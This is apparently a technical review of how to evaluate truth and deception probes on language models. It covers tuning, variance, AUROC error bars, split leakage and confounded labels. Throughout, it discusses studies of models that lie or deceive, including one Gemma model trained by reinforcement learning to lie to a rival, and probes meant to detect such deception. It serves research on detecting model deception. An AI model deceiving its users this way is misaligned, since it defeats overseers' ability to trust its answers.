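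The figure of 40 trials has little bearing on linear probes. Schnabel measured progress towards the best score found within 50 trials, so the figure doesn't account for better settings outside the search range, such as those that Rendle and colleagues found by hand for iALS. It also comes from models that take a long time to train. With probes, the slow step is running the language model and storing its activations, and each fit afterwards takes a fraction of a second. Testing two penalties at every layer of a 40-layer model already takes 80 trials, but a complete grid is still quick to run. The advice also doesn't cover the choice of prompts or training statements, which can matter more than any numerical setting.

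The last option is to ask the inventors of each older method to tune it. The iALS result suggests that this can find settings that automatic searches miss. But it takes time, and the tuning would again be unequal if some inventors put in more effort than others. If the organiser of the comparison withholds the test labels, nobody can tune on them.

For truth probes, it is reasonable to search logistic regression's hyperparameters exhaustively, tune probes that need more compute until their performance levels off, and try at least a dozen prompts. Giving each method the same number of trials is best kept as a minimum for methods that need too much compute to tune fully.

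### What to report

Readers can judge a tuning budget only if the paper describes it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-technology conference. The best settings appeared in 74% of them, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. A truth-probe paper should give the following information for the new probe and for every baseline:

| What to report | What readers can check |
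|---|---|
| Each setting searched, its range and the chosen value | Whether the best value lies at the edge of the range |
| Settings left fixed, and the source of their values | Whether somebody had tuned them for another method or dataset |
| Number of trials and search method | Whether the new probe had more chances to win |
| Expected best validation score by number of trials | Whether the search had levelled off |
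| Time per trial, apart from the time to store activations | Whether equal trials also meant equal computation |
| Every prompt tried and its score | Whether the prompted baseline depended on one wording |
| Which data served for choosing and which for the final score | Whether luck in selection could have raised the result |
| Published and rerun scores of each older method | Whether it ran correctly and in its intended setting |
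| The gain over each baseline with default and with tuned settings | How much of the gain comes from tuning |

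## Measuring variation across seeds, samples and datasets

Two equally good probes with equal tuning will rarely get the same score. The term $\varepsilon$ in the equation for the reported gain stands for this random variation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for example, reported an AUROC of 0.915 for DRIFT on HaluBench with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.911 for logistic regression on a single layer. Whether this lead of 0.004 means anything depends on how much it would change if someone repeated the experiment, and on which parts they repeated.

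### What repeated seeds measure

Researchers often train a probe several times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. This measures only part of the variation:

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Do repeated seeds measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order of examples | Train again from a new seed | Yes |
| Training examples | Draw new ones and refit | Only if the seed also sets the split |
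| Test examples | Draw new ones, or resample the old ones | Only if the seed also sets the split |
| Chosen settings | Repeat the whole search | Not if the settings stay fixed |
| Prompt template | Try other wordings | No |
| Language model | Try other models | No |
| Dataset | Try other datasets | No |

A penalised logistic regression gives the same probe from every seed once it has converged, because its loss has a single minimum. A standard deviation of zero over ten seeds therefore doesn't show that the result is reliable. Neural probes and CCS do depend on the seed, which is why the original CCS procedure kept the best of ten restarts.

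Papers don't always explain what a seed changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports results from three seeds for a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On the original model, it ranged from 0.720 to 0.746. The original model is the same in all three runs, so the wider spread must come from the probe's training or the choice of examples. Scores near 1 have little room to vary, so the small standard deviation is a poor guide to how much scores vary for probes that score 0.75.

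### Which sources matter most

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several of these sources separately on five tasks, including image classification and judging the sentiment of film reviews. For each source, they trained a network 200 times, varying only that source. Drawing new examples caused the most variance. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as reordering the training examples or repeating the search for settings.

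On the three classification tasks, a formula using only the error rate and test set size predicted the variation from new examples well, so most of that variation comes from the limited number of test examples. The exact proportions may differ for truth probes, which are much smaller than these networks, but their test sets are often small too.

Averaging many runs can't remove variation that all the runs share. If each run's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs has variance

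$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 ,$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. In the task where changing only the starting weights helped most, even 100 runs were worth only about two runs in which everything changed, including the search for settings. Changing everything except the search was worth between two and 100 such runs, depending on the task. It took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when every run included its own search.

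Suppose a neural probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds and 0.014 across possible test sets. Averaging over ten seeds on one test set reduces the standard error across seeds to 0.0016, but the uncertainty about the probe's performance on new statements is still about 0.014. The narrow intervals that Musgrave and colleagues got from ten runs also apply only to a fixed set of test images.

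Error bars in the same chart can measure different sources of variation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains each probe with 100 seeds and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Its error bars for probes show how the result might change with another 100 seeds, while those for prompted language models show the noise from a limited test set. Readers therefore can't judge the gap between a probe and a prompted model by checking whether their error bars overlap.

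*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds the variance between training runs to the variance from resampling test items. For models with only one run, it uses the between-run variance pooled from models with several runs.

### The prompt template

Prompt wording can matter far more than seeds. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model was processing a fact under an honest or a dishonest instruction, such as to pretend to be "an honest person". The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the layer, the training facts and the tokens, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

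| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the range of options tested. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions, seven of them about behaviour that isn't deceptive, but compared only three layers on Gemma. Including early layers would probably have increased the share due to the choice of layer. Still, someone who trains a probe with 20 seeds but only one pair of instructions would miss most of the variation Natarajan and colleagues found.

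### The standard error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the variation due to the test sample. For an AUROC of $A$ on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}} ,$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

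Here $Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and $Q_2$ the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. For $A=0.91$, $Q_1$ is 0.835, $Q_2$ is 0.867 and $A^2$ is 0.828. With 50 true and 50 false statements, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0819+49\times0.0068+49\times0.0390}{2500}}\approx 0.030 .$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.85 to 0.97. With 250 statements of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.014 and the interval narrows to 0.88–0.94. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many statements.

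The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular distribution of scores, but the result depends little on that assumption. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on 40 test sets from drug research. The two agreed closely, and the largest differences were on the sets with only 8 and 16 positives.

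Readers can also use the formula to check a published interval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an interval of 0.889 to 0.938 for DRIFT on HaluBench, which has 250 responses of each kind. They describe holding out 20% of the data for testing, which is 100 responses and should give an interval of about 0.86 to 0.97. The published interval is about as wide as one computed from all 500 responses, and their TruthfulQA intervals also match the width expected from the full dataset. Either they scored every response by cross-validation or the intervals are too narrow.

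### Comparing two probes on the same examples

When two probes face the same test set, an unusually easy sample raises both scores, so part of the error cancels in the difference. If $r$ is the correlation between the errors of the two AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}.$$

In their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), Hanley and McNeil give a way to estimate $r$ and note that correcting for it can make a test considerably more sensitive.

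When both standard errors are 0.014 and $r=0.8$, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009. DRIFT's lead of 0.004 is about half a standard error, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.021. The interval includes a useful gain, no gain and a loss, so the comparison is undecided. If the test used only 100 responses, the standard error would be about 0.019. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also call the two methods statistically indistinguishable on HaluBench.

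They draw the same conclusion about TruthfulQA, where the single-layer probe scored 0.751 and DRIFT scored 0.729, because the intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals don't show that a difference is insignificant when both methods share a test set. If the intervals are correct, the lead of 0.022 is significant for any $r$ above about 0.6, and it is nearly three standard errors when $r$ is 0.8. The single-layer probe also scored higher on 11 of the 12 models.

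The paired bootstrap measures the difference directly, without a value for $r$:

1. Score every test answer with both probes.
2. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Take all the answers to each question drawn.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval.

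Several answers to the same question aren't independent evidence, so it matters to draw questions rather than individual answers. Medical researchers have the same problem when one patient has several lesions. In that case, the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*.

A rough correction for $m$ answers per question multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between answers to the same question. Rathmayr and colleagues resampled individual responses, although the six models in RAGTruth answered the same prompts. A correlation of 0.2 would double the variance. The interval for their probe's lead of 0.030 would then widen from 0.015–0.045 to about 0.009–0.051, but the lead would still be significant.

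Grouping answers by question can also narrow a confidence interval. If every question has one true and one false answer, a question that raises both scores barely affects which is higher. Resampling whole questions accounts for grouping whether it widens or narrows the interval.

This bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it omits variation from training examples and seeds. To include it, a researcher must draw new splits and retrain both probes on each. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same split and, where possible, the same seed each time, so that shared variation cancels here too.

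### Correcting for many comparisons

If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, the probability that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Comparing a new probe with five baselines on nine combinations of model and dataset takes 45 comparisons, so a gain in any one of them is significant only if $p<0.05/45\approx0.0011$.

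Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/45$, the next smallest with $0.05/44$, and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold.

Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary depends on the claim. It is necessary for "Our probe wins on at least one dataset", because every additional dataset is another chance to win by luck. Additional baselines make "Our probe beats all five baselines on this dataset" harder to establish, so that claim needs no correction if all five tests are significant at the usual threshold. The number of comparisons should include those that the paper leaves out.

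These corrections don't fix a score inflated by selection noise. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, tried all their deception-specific instructions on each of ten test datasets and reported the best result for each, which raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. They call the higher figure a performance ceiling found after the fact. A single probe chosen on validation data reached 0.721.

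### Nine wins and almost no gain

Lee and colleagues report that LayerMix beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.0004 and 0.0086. Nine wins would have a probability of 1 in 512 if the methods were equally good and the results independent, but the average gain was only 0.002.

A count of wins doesn't show how large they are. LayerMix averages probes from the five highest-scoring layers, so it makes nearly the same errors as the best single probe, and even a tiny advantage can produce a win every time. One of the datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue, has 20,000 examples. If half are positive, an AUROC of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.0014. With a correlation of 0.98 between the methods, the standard error of the difference is 0.0003. A lead of 0.001 would then be highly statistically significant but make no practical difference.

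The nine results aren't independent either, because they come from three models and three datasets. If LayerMix suits the questions in one dataset, it can outperform the baseline on that dataset with all three models. Lee and colleagues report tests with $p<0.001$, but these compare LayerMix with the last layer and the middle layer, which are weaker baselines than the best layer.

It helps to decide how large a gain would matter before running the experiment. Rathmayr and colleagues set a margin of 0.015 before comparing two ways of keeping their probe from overfitting. One did better by less than that margin, so they kept the other, which needs no tuning.

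### Why one dataset is not enough

A claim about detecting truth in general is a claim about datasets that nobody has tested yet. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gain between datasets, $\sigma_t$ the noise from each test sample and $s$ the noise between seeds. With $D$ independent datasets and $k$ seeds on each, the average gain has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma_t^2+s^2/k}{D}} .$$

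If $\tau=0.03$, $\sigma_t=0.009$ and $s=0.005$, the standard error is 0.031 with one hundred seeds on one dataset, but 0.010 with one seed on each of ten datasets, which takes a tenth of the training runs. Adding seeds reduces only the contribution from $s$, which is already the smallest of the three.

The value of 0.03 is realistic. On average, DRIFT scored about the same as the single-layer probe on HaluBench and 0.037 lower on TruthfulQA. Absolute scores vary even more. The default probe of Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.984 on one deception dataset and 0.374, worse than chance, on another, with a standard deviation of 0.165 across all ten.

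Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) show in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* that probes which score the same when trained and tested on one dataset can differ widely when trained on other datasets. Their probes predict which of a model's answers are unreliable, and are scored from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA on a middle layer and a one-layer transformer probe both scored 0.63 when training and test data came from the same dataset. When the training data came from other datasets, SAPLMA scored 0.46 and the transformer 0.17. The probability the model gave to its whole answer, a baseline that needs no training, scored 0.57 in both cases.

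Of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one type of change in the data, and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Differences in the choice of datasets may therefore explain part of the disagreement about whether probes transfer.

Few papers use enough datasets for a formal test across them. The commonly used Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the sizes of gains and losses. With five datasets, even five wins give a two-sided $p$-value of 0.0625, which isn't significant at the 0.05 level. Six wins out of six give 0.031. With fewer datasets, Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to test each one separately, correct for multiple comparisons and require an improvement on all of them.

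### How many runs, models and datasets

The evidence should vary whatever the claim generalises over. These are reasonable minimums:

| Claim | Runs of each method | Language models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trained probe beats that one here | One, with a paired bootstrap | One | One |
| This way of training probes is better here | 29, each with a new split and seed | One | One |
| It is better across language models | Five splits per model | Six, from several families | One |
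| It is better at detecting truth in general | Five splits per dataset | Three | Six, with different kinds of falsehood |

The figure of 29 comes from Bouthillier and colleagues, who suggest calling method A better than method B only if A would win at least 75% of paired runs. They estimate A's probability of winning from its share of wins, and require the confidence interval to lie above 50% and extend beyond 75%. With 29 runs, the false positive and false negative rates are each about 5%. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and produced about 10% false positives. The six models and six datasets are the smallest numbers that can give a significant result in a Wilcoxon test.

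If a full set of 29 runs takes too much compute, a short pilot can show how many seeds are worth running. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gain between seeds. Seed variation adds only about 5% to the total standard error once $s/\sqrt{k}$ is a third of $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}$. With an $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}$ of 0.009, reaching that level takes about three or four seeds if $s$ is 0.005, but about 50 if it is 0.02.

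The smallest gain that a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. For two fixed probes with AUROCs near 0.91, this gives:

| True and false statements | SE of one AUROC | Smallest detectable gain, $r=0.8$ | Smallest detectable gain, $r=0.95$ |
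|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of each | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 250 of each | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 of each | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Detecting a true gain of 0.004 would take about 9,000 statements of each kind with $r=0.8$, or 2,250 with $r=0.95$. Before collecting the data, a researcher can estimate $r$ by bootstrapping a small pilot set and correlating the two AUROCs across resamples.

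For a claim across models or datasets, the standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation of the individual gains divided by the square root of their number. DRIFT's lead over the single-layer probe on HaluBench ranged from −0.026 to 0.025 across the 12 models, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The average lead was 0.0004, with an interval of about ±0.010. The smallest average gain that 12 models could detect was about 0.014, which is slightly more than 2.8 standard errors because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. This limit is probably somewhat higher in practice because the models are not fully independent. Two of them are DeepSeek versions of Llama and Qwen models.

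## Checking for dataset overlap and correlated labels

A comparison with strong baselines, equal tuning and correct error bars can still mislead if the data are flawed. Related examples may appear in both the training and test sets, so that the test partly measures memorization. The truth labels may also correlate so closely with a confounder that the scores can't show which of the two a probe has learned.

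### How truth datasets overlap

Exact duplicates are easy to find and remove. Most overlap in truth data is between examples that differ by a few words.

| Form of overlap | Example | Likely effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers to one question | TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with several right and wrong answers | Up, if the right answers to a question resemble one another |
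| A statement and its negation | "Krasnodar is in Russia" and "Krasnodar is not in Russia" | Down, because the labels are opposite |
| Repeated people, places or passages | Several questions about one scientist | Up or down, depending on whether the labels agree |
| Shared templates | Every statement reads "The city of … is in …" | Up, compared with other wordings |
| Reused collections | One paper's training statements become another paper's test | Up, in what looks like a test of transfer |

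The dataset in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), ScientistQA, contains several questions about each scientist. A random 80/20 split therefore puts questions about the same scientist on both sides, even though no row appears twice.

Reuse across papers is harder to spot. Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements were the training data for two honesty probes that von Klinski and colleagues later retested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) built one of its transfer tests from the same collection. A probe might do well on that test because it was trained on the same statements.

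### How negated twins push a score below chance

Marks and Tegmark made one of their datasets by inserting "not" into the statements of another. When researchers combine the two, each city appears in four statements:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The city of Krasnodar is in Russia | true |
| The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa | false |
| The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia | false |
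| The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa | true |

Suppose a probe learns only whether each city's training statements were mostly true or mostly false. If the last statement is in the test set and the other three are in the training set, Krasnodar appears in one true and two false training statements, so the probe leans towards "false" even though the test statement is true. The probe leans towards the wrong label whichever of the four is in the test set, because removing a true statement leaves mostly false ones, and vice versa.

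With a random 80/20 split, the test set contains more than one statement about some cities. If the probe scores each statement by the number of true training statements about its city minus the number of false ones, its AUROC is about 0.07. On the original dataset alone, where each city has one true and one false statement, the AUROC would be 0.02. A grouped split keeps all statements about a city together, so the probe has no training statements about the test cities and its AUROC is 0.5.

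*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) measured the same effect on real activations. The probe had to detect whether a passage contradicted the known answer to a question, and each example had one version with a contradiction and one without. When a random split separated the two versions, accuracy at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.244. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Someone who saw only the first number might reverse the probe's sign and report an accuracy of 0.76 from a layer with very little usable signal.

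Overlap of this kind can also change which method scores highest. Flexible probes memorise more of the training data, so their scores fall more when the test set contains near-copies of training statements with the opposite label, and rise more when it contains duplicates of training rows, as Simon Roth's experiments on leakage showed.

### Auditing the split

An audit takes five steps:

1. Record the question, the people or places, the template, the source and the contrast pair of every example.
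2. Search for near-duplicates between training and test data. Remove "not", capitals and punctuation and look for exact matches, then rank the remaining pairs by shared words or embedding similarity and read the closest ones.
3. Put examples that share a question, an entity or a pair into one group, and assign whole groups to one side. Do the same for the validation data, because overlap there can lead to a bad choice of layer.
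4. Hold out a whole topic, then a whole template, then a whole dataset, and report each score separately.
5. Report the scores under the random and the grouped split for the new probe and every baseline, with the same number of training examples.

The last step can change a result considerably. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares two ways of splitting the data for its confidence probe on the smaller of two models. When the data was split by solution, so that solutions to the same problem could be on both sides, one of the main differences between groups of reasoning steps was 0.085. When the data was split by problem, that difference fell by more than half, to 0.037.

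Grouping doesn't work if too many examples are linked. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 statements that each join two facts, such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany". If these statements pair about 800 cities at random, chains of shared cities connect roughly 98% of the cities into one group, and a grouped split would have to put almost all the statements on one side. Dividing the cities first and then writing the joined statements within each part avoids this problem.

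A random split doesn't prove that leakage produced a result. Poulis and colleagues randomly split each dataset 70/30, and the same cities occur in their plain and negated statements. Memorised city-country pairs could therefore explain why their early-layer probes ranked false negated statements above true ones. But many of these probes were also nearly perfect on unseen plain statements, so they had learned something that generalises to new pairs.

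Poulis and colleagues' explanation fits better. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, a direction whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains "not" accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 9% for a direction that keeps its meaning with or without "not". By layer 16, the second direction accounts for more. An early-layer probe may mostly detect whether the city and country belong together, in which case it would fail on negated statements under any split. A grouped split would confirm this.

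### Why transfer studies disagree

Holding out whole datasets tests transfer as well as overlap, and recent studies seem to disagree about how well truth probes transfer.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained logistic probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. They used seven datasets and three models, and tuned the penalty by cross-validation. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to biology or arithmetic. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on that dataset. Neither a weighted sum of six probes, one per dataset, nor a more complex network closed the gap.

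This matters for anyone setting an alarm threshold. Azizian and colleagues calibrated a threshold on six datasets so that the probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers. On the seventh dataset, it accepted 25% on average, but 47% or more in a fifth of the cases.

Ying and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on lies where the model changes its answer to agree with the user and on lies where the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. Because a single probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, Ying and colleagues concluded that models have both general and narrow truth directions.

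That success came from a probe trained on every domain. The two studies' results are more similar than their titles suggest, because Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all of their datasets together, and it performed nearly as well as the dedicated probes. The studies differ mainly in their conclusions from this result.

Joint training can't settle whether two datasets share a truth feature. Suppose general-knowledge statements lie at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, while arithmetic statements lie at (0, 1) if true and (0, −1) if false. The general-knowledge probe (1, 0) gives every arithmetic statement the same score, so its AUROC on arithmetic is 0.5. The sum of the two probes, (1, 1), separates true from false perfectly in both sets, even though they share no truth feature. Azizian and colleagues found that summing separately trained probes worked about as well as joint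 training, as one would expect if the directions were mostly separate.

Ying and colleagues offer evidence beyond the joint probe. They found several perpendicular directions that each work across all domains, and after removing these, they found others that work in only one. But they acknowledge that the general directions could be sums of narrow ones. When they added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the narrow ones slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general one weakened it. To detect a new kind of lie, a probe must work without examples of it, and both studies report failures on this test.

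### What a small angle between probes means

Claims that two probes are "orthogonal" are based on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Azizian and colleagues found values mostly below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no cosine above 0.31 between the probes for any two of its three tasks, in any of five models. But two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the size Azizian and colleagues used for their main results, rarely have a cosine above 0.04. A value of 0.3 is therefore small, but much larger than unrelated directions would give.

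The ordinary cosine also counts dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues correct for this with

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. Take two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes $w_A=(1,3)$ and $w_B=(1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite probes. Yet they give almost the same scores, because the second entry barely changes, and the corrected value is 0.998.

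In the paper's tests, the corrected cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the corrected cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and separates it almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as having a high AUROC. Computing the corrected cosine also requires labelled data from the new domain, which could be used to measure transfer directly.

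### Other reasons for a failed transfer

A probe may fail on new data because the signal has moved or because there is little signal to find. Poulis and colleagues asked models to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored about 0.6 on lists of five. A new probe trained on the longer lists reached only about 0.75, so the original probe recovered roughly 40% of the available improvement over chance. Even probes trained on lists of the same length as the test lists began to score lower at three cities, where the task first requires real counting. Llama-3.1-8B may often fail to compute the answer, in which case no probe could detect it.

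The prompt also affects transfer. With plain statements, probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, but it still failed on counting. A paper that tests only one prompt could therefore report either poor or near-perfect transfer to simple facts, depending on the prompt.

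In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe on each altered version of the data instead of reusing the old one. They added typos, changed the word order, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the scores of probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less usual. Since the new probes had seen the altered wording in training, their lower scores suggest that the activations themselves separated true from false less clearly.

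Negation was an exception, because a small neural network did as well when trained on negated statements as when trained on the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which failed on negated sentences, had therefore probably learned the wrong feature even though the data contained a better one.

Some failures depend on how a test defines a lie. In the "dishonest person" test by Ying and colleagues, the user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would score 0 on this test. The probes scored 0.55, so they followed neither the facts nor the user's expectation consistently. Von Klinski and colleagues label such cases by factual correctness instead, so a detector could fail one test because it passes the other.

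High transfer scores should also be compared with the scores of random directions. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B split biographies containing a wrong year into single claims. The model either copied that year (62 claims) or replaced it with the right one from memory (108 claims), and Yen applied the probe for contradictory passages to these claims. At the last layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, but the middle 95% of random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91. With groups of this size, sampling noise alone would give a range of only about 0.41 to 0.59. The two groups of claims seem to differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent, giving an AUROC above or below 0.5.

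An AUROC of 0.91 at layer 19 was within the range of scores from random directions. After correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer stood out from the random directions, and that result depended on how Yen drew them. A model that directly compared each claim with its source scored 0.998, though the contrast was easy for it. For a transfer test on a small, uniform dataset, a few hundred random directions are a more demanding baseline than 0.5 and take almost no time to run.

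### When truth coincides with another label

A grouped split can't help if truth always goes together with something else in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
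|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher trains only on conversations with allies, the two label columns are identical. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" are then the same probe, and no amount of tuning or validation on allies can distinguish them. With rivals, the labels are opposite, so the probe's two AUROCs must satisfy

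$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 .$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. The first probe's low score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

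The second probe had an advantage because it learned from about 700 examples, including labelled lies, while the first learned from about 350. Jayabahu acknowledges this but didn't test the two at equal size, which could be done by training the second probe on 175 conversations of each kind. The kind of example probably matters more than the number, because more conversations with allies could not have separated the two labels.

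When two labels coincide in the training data, it is unclear which one a probe has learned, but the probe doesn't always fail. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on conversations with rivals. In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were trained with different system prompts. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. A researcher could not have used validation accuracy to choose between them.

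The perfect score of 1.000 should also be treated with some caution, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a copy of it. The random split also allowed the same prompts to appear in both training and test. Jayabahu addressed both problems with a version where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both listeners stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward. However, the model lied to rivals only part of the time in this version.

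A researcher can check for correlated labels by tabulating truth against each other recorded property, such as the system prompt, the answer letter, the length or the model that wrote the text. An empty cell in a table means the training data can't separate some of the labels. If the property is measured on a scale, the researcher can compute its correlation with truth instead. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of their city statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text, but at −0.63 for the negated statements. Training on both sets should therefore make a probe less likely to learn probability instead of truth.

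### Lie detectors against three confounders

von Klinski and colleagues applied this idea to published probes. They wrote 1,486 yes-or-no questions for 15 characters who hold false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. Each of three models answered every question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character.

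Counting the combinations of system prompt and label shows that all 4,458 true answers follow the assistant's prompt and all 4,458 false ones follow a character's. A probe could therefore score 1 by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the character's prompt, so that only the answer differs.

They also wrote three tests that set truth against one confounder at a time:

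- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the wrong one in the required form, "[11]".

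The comparison covers eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
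| Honest or untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
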